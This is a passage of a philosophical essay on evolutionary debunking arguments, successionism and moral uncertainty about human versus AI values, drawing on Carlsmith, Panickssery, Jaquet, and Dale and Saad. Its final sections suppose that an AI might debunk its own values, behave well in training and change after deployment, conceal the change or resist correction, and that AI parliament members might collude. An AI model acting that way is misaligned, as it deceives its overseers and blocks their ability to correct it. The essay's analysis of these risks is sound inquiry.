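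Carlsmith admits that this doesn't clear AI developers. They repeatedly adjust existing systems, and if one of those systems already has values and interests of its own, adjusting it may be more like brainwashing Alice than creating Bob. A dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself would still be a tyrant, even if none of the copies objected.

But stepping back would leave the future to be shaped by chance, natural selection and other people, just as Ruth chooses to leave the result to everyone else if she stays at home. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that any of these has a better claim to shape the future. Natural selection produced parasitic wasps, and it doesn't prevent deer from burning in forest fires. Someone might revere nature anyway, but Carlsmith points out that humans and their choices are also part of it.

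Lewis also doubted that people who could rewrite their own values would have any basis for deciding whether to do so, since they would be using their sense of duty to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith answers that we would refuse to be made to love rocks and cruelty because we love joy now, which resembles Sekatskaya's point about the Psychopathy Pill.

### Preferring one's own kind

In a LessWrong post, *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind. She often hears that it is arbitrary to define value so that it requires biological humans. She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify, but her objection doesn't depend on it. She wouldn't have her relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about humanity.

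She says that biology hardwired this preference in her but doesn't claim that it tracks an independent truth, so a debunker has no such claim to undermine. When a commenter suggests that she is assuming moral realism, she replies that she values her own family more than his but wouldn't expect him to value her family more than his own. She does expect them to share an interest in being allowed to prefer their own families, and in the survival of their species.

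Her view doesn't require humans to stay as they are. She accepts gradual change if each generation descends from the one before and has its approval, as when apes became humans. She contrasts this with a case in which apes raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over. She values each generation for itself, not only as a step towards a better one.

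A commenter objects that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress, so having a drive doesn't mean endorsing it. Another commenter replies that we can keep some drives without giving up anything else we care about, whereas the urge to hurt opponents interferes with our other goals. The first commenter doesn't think the love of humans is so harmless, because he also wants happiness and variety of experience, and a world reserved entirely for humans might have less of both.

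He is right about endorsement. If the evolutionary origin of Panickssery's preference doesn't discredit it, that origin doesn't support it either. Her preference has support because she still holds it after considering what it would require giving up, which is the sort of scrutiny Street's view calls for. Some people will reach a different conclusion. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, and warns that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. If these people have thought the matter through and care about total happiness above everything, Panickssery can't refute them by describing her own feelings. She can still oppose them and point out that most people don't share their goal.

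### If humans may prefer their own, who else may?

The obvious problem with this permission is that others can claim it too. If Ruth may vote for her own kind because it is hers, the agents may work for theirs. A white supremacist could also say that he has a deep preference for his own kind, and that nobody has given him a neutral reason to drop it.

If an AI agent makes no mistake in pursuing its own values, it doesn't follow that humans make a mistake in resisting it. Two tennis players can each reasonably try to win, and neither has to help the other. But if neither side can appeal to a standard that the other must accept, they have to bargain or fight, and bargaining is usually better for both.

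Commenters on Panickssery's post discuss one possible bargain. People with ordinary attachments would get everything within a billion light years of the Earth, and people with grand, impartial ambitions would get the rest, out to 45 billion. If we treat both regions as spheres and ignore the expansion of space, the first group's share is

(1 / 45)³ = 1 / 91,125,

or about 0.001 per cent of the total. Another commenter thinks the outer limit should be nearer 10 billion light years, which would raise the share to 0.1 per cent. Either share would be vast by human standards, so a preference for one's own kind need not be a demand for everything. The trouble is that some preferences concern what other people do. Nobody who objects to factory farms would be satisfied if someone filled a different part of the universe with vegans.

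The comparison with white supremacy is harder to answer, but part of the answer is that being allowed to prefer your own doesn't entitle you to harm others. A mother may read bedtime stories to her own son and not to the neighbours' children, but she may not steal their medicine for him. Carlsmith develops this idea in another essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He thinks that human values cover how to treat those who don't share them. Most of us, for example, believe that we should leave peaceful people alone even when we think they are wasting their lives.

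Carlsmith tests this with a sect of law-abiding, friendly people who spend their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours have no more right to interfere with them than with stamp collectors. If the sect grew so rich and powerful by honest means that most of the future's resources would go into paperclips, Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he also thinks it would be very different from murder or theft, and would justify competing with the sect but not attacking it. He would extend the same tolerance to peaceful AIs that have interests of their own. If we excluded them from any say in the future merely because their values would make it worse by our standards, we would have the same reason to exclude many humans.

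This limits what Ruth may do. She may vote to keep the farmland, and she may defend it if the agents try to seize it. She may not torture the agents on the grounds that they aren't human, and her reason for voting to keep the farmland doesn't depend on thinking that their suffering, if they can suffer, matters less than hers. The white supremacist usually wants to deny other people their rights as well as favour his own relatives and customs, and he typically supports that denial with false beliefs about those people.

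But the limit comes from human values such as fairness, and Carlsmith admits that liberal tolerance isn't a neutral arbiter. A racist who had no false beliefs, cared nothing for fairness and was perfectly consistent would be another Caligula. Street would have to say he had reason to act as he did, while Blackburn and Gibbard could say he ought not to. On either view the rest of us could have good reason to stop him, but neither gives us an argument he would have to accept.

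## What follows if the debunking is partial or uncertain?

So far Ruth has voted on the assumption that selection discredits human and AI values alike, but she probably wouldn't be sure of that. Philosophers dispute every step of the evolutionary argument, and someone who has followed the dispute may reasonably think that the argument has a fair chance of being right, or that it discredits only some values.

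Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that a debunking argument can matter even if it is unsound, because it affects how confident people should be in their moral views. Their working paper is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They imagine an engineer deciding which values to give an AI. Her own values are correct, but her evidence misleadingly suggests that their evolutionary origins debunk them. Dale and Saad don't think she should simply build those values into the AI.

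Suppose Ruth is 90 per cent confident that a future with great-grandchildren is better than the agents' future. She would drop to 50 per cent if she were sure the debunking argument was sound, and she gives it a 60 per cent chance of being sound. Her confidence should then be

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66,

even if the argument contains a mistake that nobody has found yet.

Her confidence shouldn't fall to zero, though. Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, point out that if you are certain a moral view is false, you think no future evidence could support it. A debunking argument only takes away evidence, so it can't justify that certainty.

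### Checking values one at a time

The parity argument compares human values as a whole with AI values as a whole. If debunking works against only some values, it may discredit much of one set and little of the other, so we have to compare particular values.

Human belief in retribution holds that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to get the punishment they deserve. In *The Evolution of Retribution*, Wiegman (2017) traces this belief to anger, and uses an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter to illustrate how anger may have helped our ancestors. Groups of four strangers each received 20 units of money and could invest any of it in a common project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If three people invested everything and the fourth invested nothing, the three ended up with 24 units each and the free-rider with 44. By the sixth round, 58.9 per cent of players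 were investing nothing. In another version, where players could pay one unit to take three away from somebody else, 38.9 per cent were investing everything they had by the sixth round.

The players punished free-riders they would never meet again, even in the last round, when they had nothing to gain from it. They also said that free-riders made them angry. Wiegman suggests that selection may have favoured anger because punishment keeps people cooperating. If so, we feel that punishment is good in itself only because it has kept people cooperating, and the feeling is poor evidence that punishment has any value beyond that.

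This argument is meant to apply only to retributive beliefs. It gives us no reason to doubt that cooperation is good or that pain is bad, and someone who accepts it can still support prisons because they deter crime. Wiegman needs the evolutionary story only to be possible, since he wants to show that evolution could undermine one group of intuitions without undermining all the others. To conclude that our retributive beliefs are in fact unjustified, we would need better evidence that the story is true.

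AI agents might form a similar belief about computing power. Suppose agents with more of it finish more jobs, so customers keep the agents that acquire it, and these agents come to judge that computing power is good in itself. They would be making the mistake Wiegman attributes to angry people, since competition favoured getting computing power only for what agents could do with it. But if an agent merely thinks that computing power is useful, its belief is true and easy to check.

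Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, attributes the belief that humans matter more than other creatures largely to tribalism, our tendency to favour our own group. In one study he cites, British participants matched names with words such as "pet" and "citizen", and paired the animal words with French names more often than with English ones. This suggests that people think of animals somewhat as they think of foreigners.

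Jaquet gives two reasons to distrust moral beliefs that come from tribalism. One is the usual evolutionary reason, that tribalism would have spread whether or not outsiders mattered less. The other is that tribalism is unreliable, because it also produces racist beliefs. This should worry even people who think evolution generally leads us towards moral truth. But someone who thinks evolution debunks all moral beliefs can't use this second reason, because it relies on the judgement that racism is wrong.

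He is writing about animals, but people could easily treat AIs as outsiders too. Dale and Saad consider the possibility that humans are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation open to our ancestors. They think this might debunk a rule that excluded digital minds' preferences when people decide which values AIs should have.

The corresponding AI belief would be that an agent's own copies matter more than anyone else, or that there should be as many of them as possible. If competition favours self-copying, agents with this belief will leave more copies whether or not the belief is true. Jaquet's evolutionary reason for distrust therefore applies equally to their belief and ours. His other reason doesn't yet apply, because nobody has documented the false beliefs that such favouritism has produced in AIs. Wiegman's argument doesn't apply either, because selection favours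 copying itself rather than some further result of copying.

The AI values do no better than the human ones on these two comparisons. Other comparisons may give different results, since competition doesn't explain an AI's honesty if the developer would have kept it even when it lost money.

### What is left when "humans matter more" goes

Jaquet says that his argument, like other undercutting arguments, gives us "no reason to disbelieve" that humans matter more than other animals. He also thinks tribalism may be only one cause of the belief. His earlier paper, *A debunking argument against speciesism* (2019), traces the belief to the discomfort of people who eat meat but think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily. They can relieve it by deciding that animals don't matter much.

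He proposes that we subtract from our confidence whatever these defective causes contributed. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that humans matter more, and that tribalism and discomfort about meat each contributed 25 percentage points. She is then justified in being at most 40 per cent confident. This arithmetic assumes that the two contributions don't overlap. It also doesn't settle how she should divide the remaining 60 per cent between the view that others matter equally and the view that others matter more.

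Dale and Saad describe this as a gap in our beliefs about the moral standing of humans and AIs, and think we may have to fill it before we can decide which values to give AIs. Jaquet fills the gap in the animal case with other intuitions. For example, he thinks we shouldn't treat peaceful, intelligent aliens the way we treat animals, and that purely biological features are morally irrelevant. He concludes that similar interests deserve similar weight, whatever the species. If this extends to AIs, then an AI's interest in continuing to exist, if it has one, would count as much as a similar human interest, but no more than it.

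Jaquet's intuitions about aliens may have an evolutionary explanation too. He accepts that "the game is draw" if the same kind of influence shaped both sides' beliefs, but replies that there is much better evidence that tribalism evolved than that our whole moral sense did. If he is right, people can use some of their values to debunk others. An AI could do the same if some of its values didn't come from competition.

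### A vote under uncertainty

One way to act under moral uncertainty is to follow whichever theory you find most probable. Mogensen and MacAskill object that the answer depends on how you count theories. If you give utilitarianism 40 per cent and its rival 60, you follow the rival, but if you describe the rival as two theories with 30 per cent each, you follow utilitarianism. They prefer to multiply an option's value on each theory by that theory's probability and add up the results.

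Suppose Ruth's ballot has a third proposal, under which the agents would lease part of the farmland, people would keep the rest, and voters could change the arrangement later. Ruth thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that no values are justified, and she assumes for now that nothing would matter in that case. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that human values are better by 100 units, and a 10 per cent chance that AI values are better by 100 units. The lease would secure 90 units in either of the last two cases.

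| Ruth's vote | Nothing matters (80%) | Human values are better (10%) | AI values are better (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to human values | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Commit to AI values | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Lease | 0 | 90 | 90 | 18 |

The most probable case doesn't affect the ranking. Even if Ruth gave each set of values only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being better, the three expected values would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.18, and she should still vote for the lease.

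In *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006), the philosopher Jacob Ross argues for ignoring such cases. He calls theories deflationary if they undermine the importance of ethical questions, as nihilism does. He holds that we should reject an absolutely deflationary theory as a basis for action, however probable it is. If nothing matters, Ruth loses nothing by voting as though something did. The argument isn't evidence that anything matters, and it doesn't apply to theories on which the options differ only slightly in value. Ross thinks we have to weigh the probability of those theories against how much is at stake on the others.

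However, we can easily ignore too much. Mogensen and MacAskill imagine someone who can electrocute one person to stop a villain from electrocuting two others. She is 70 per cent confident in utilitarianism, which tells her to do it, and 30 per cent confident in a theory that forbids it. If she comes to doubt that pain is bad, her best choice stays the same, because both theories imply that her choice wouldn't matter if pain weren't bad. But suppose the second theory also forbids electrocuting people without their consent even when it does them no harm. Then, on Mogensen and MacAskill's figures, she should refuse once she is 90 per cent confident that pain isn't bad.

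Ruth faces a similar complication. Even if no values are *justified*, one future may still be far better than the other, as a moral realist would say. Suppose that in the 80 per cent case one future really is better by 100 units, each is equally likely to be the better one, and nobody will ever find out which. A blind commitment is then worth 50. The lease is worth 45 if it again loses a tenth of the value and ends in a blind choice. Across all the cases, committing to either side is worth 50 and leasing 54. If the chance of this case were 90 per cent instead of 80, with the rest divided equally as before, committing would be better, at 50 to 49.5. Ross's argument doesn't help here because something does matter in this case, even though nobody knows what.

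Debunking human and AI values equally also needn't make them equally probable. Suppose Ruth began with 60 per cent for human values, 20 per cent for AI values and 20 per cent for nothing mattering, and the argument cuts the first two figures by three-quarters, to 15 and 5 per cent. Committing to human values is now worth 15, committing to AI values 5, and the lease still 18. Human values remain three times as probable as AI values, but she may keep that ratio only if it rests at least partly on something other than the debunked intuitions.

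### Objections to keeping options open

The example measures human and AI stakes in the same units, which nobody knows how to do. A successionist may say that if AI values are better, they are better by far more than 100 units, because there could be so many more AIs than people. If the difference is more than 900 units, committing to AI values is better than the lease. But she would still need a moral argument for valuing large numbers of AIs so highly.

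Some methods use only each theory's ranking of the options. Mogensen and MacAskill discuss the Borda rule, which scores an option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. If human values are better, committing to them scores 2, the lease scores 0 and committing to AI values scores −2. If AI values are better, the 2 and −2 swap. Ruth finds the two cases equally probable, so all three options average zero, and the lease's lead comes entirely from the sizes of the numbers.

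The 90 units need explaining too. One explanation is that people will learn more about morality during the lease and then choose correctly nine times out of ten. If they will be right only half the time, the lease is worth 10, the same as committing now. A thoroughgoing debunker will say that nobody can do better than chance, because people will still be using the same suspect intuitions. So this case for waiting is strongest if the debunking is partial, because people then have something sound to learn with. Another explanation is that the two sides could share the land and each get most of what it values. That wouldn't require any learning, but it fails if either side's values demand nearly all the land.

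A successionist may also complain that waiting favours whoever is in charge. At first, humans will decide when the evidence is good enough to change the lease, and they will probably be the ones who own the land. Similarly, if a country where only men can vote held a long inquiry into whether women should, the delay would favour men. But if the agents copy themselves freely in the meantime, waiting favours the agents that spread fastest.

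This complaint is reasonable, but waiting has one advantage that doesn't depend on favouring humans. People who keep the farmland can hand it over later, whereas if no more children are born, eventually nobody will be left to take it back. The same reasoning would count against permanently deleting the agents, but not against storing them and switching them back on later.

### A parliament of AIs

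Ruth's lease leaves later decisions to human voters. Dale and Saad are more concerned with decisions that people hand over to powerful AIs. They worry that a debunking argument could persuade such an AI to do something catastrophic, so they propose giving power to a parliament of AIs that think in different ways, and letting it act only when agreement among its members is high. The members would be actual AI systems, which developers could make differ through their design, training data or instructions. In the better-known moral parliament, the delegates are imaginary and represent moral theories in proportion to how probable you find them.

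They hope that different members of the parliament will fall for different debunking arguments, so that a bad argument usually leads to inaction, which people can correct later. As a toy test, they suggest training three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would show them invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slight increase in the parliament's budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no.

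The safety of such a parliament depends on how differently its members reason. If each of three members has a one-in-five chance of accepting a bad argument, the chance that all three accept it is 1 in 125 if their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 5 if they reason exactly alike. Members that came out of the same competition are more likely to reason alike.

Dale and Saad leave open whether members should debate before voting. Debate might make the members' reasons easier for people to follow, but it could also lead to groupthink or collusion. A large parliament that required unanimity might never do anything, so nobody would want to use it. Dale and Saad also admit that the approach loses much of its appeal when doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

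### When an AI debunks its own values

An AI that can understand a debunking argument can apply it to itself. It will know that people chose its initial values, that natural selection shaped those people, and that humans often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Dale and Saad think it could then question any attempt to align it with human values, much as children sometimes reject what their parents taught them once they decide their parents had no special authority.

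A developer would struggle to keep an AI from learning about debunking arguments, because their premises are scattered throughout any large collection of human writing. An AI that couldn't reason about where beliefs come from would also reason badly about much else. If the developer blocked the word "evolutionary", a capable system would find another way to put the point. It might also notice that someone had hidden these arguments from it and infer that they were good. An AI shielded from these arguments might behave well throughout training, then change its values the first time it met one after deployment, and it might conceal the change.

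Training the AI to accept every debunking argument is no safer. People can invent an evolutionary story for almost any value, so the AI would soon lose values it ought to keep. It could even get rid of values it found inconvenient by choosing which arguments to read.

Developers could compromise by training the AI to accept good debunking arguments and reject bad ones, but experts disagree about which are which, so developers have no agreed answers to train it on. The AI could also learn the wrong lesson. If it learns to distrust tribal feelings about species, it might decide that friends and family don't matter either. Or it might hide its real response to these arguments until after its release.

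Dale and Saad conclude that it is better for AIs to change their values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much. They argue that responding wrongly could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding correctly won't make a dangerous AI safe. They want AIs to resist such changes by default and to let people correct them when the resistance is a mistake. Combining the two is hard because an AI that holds firmly to its values may also resist the correction.
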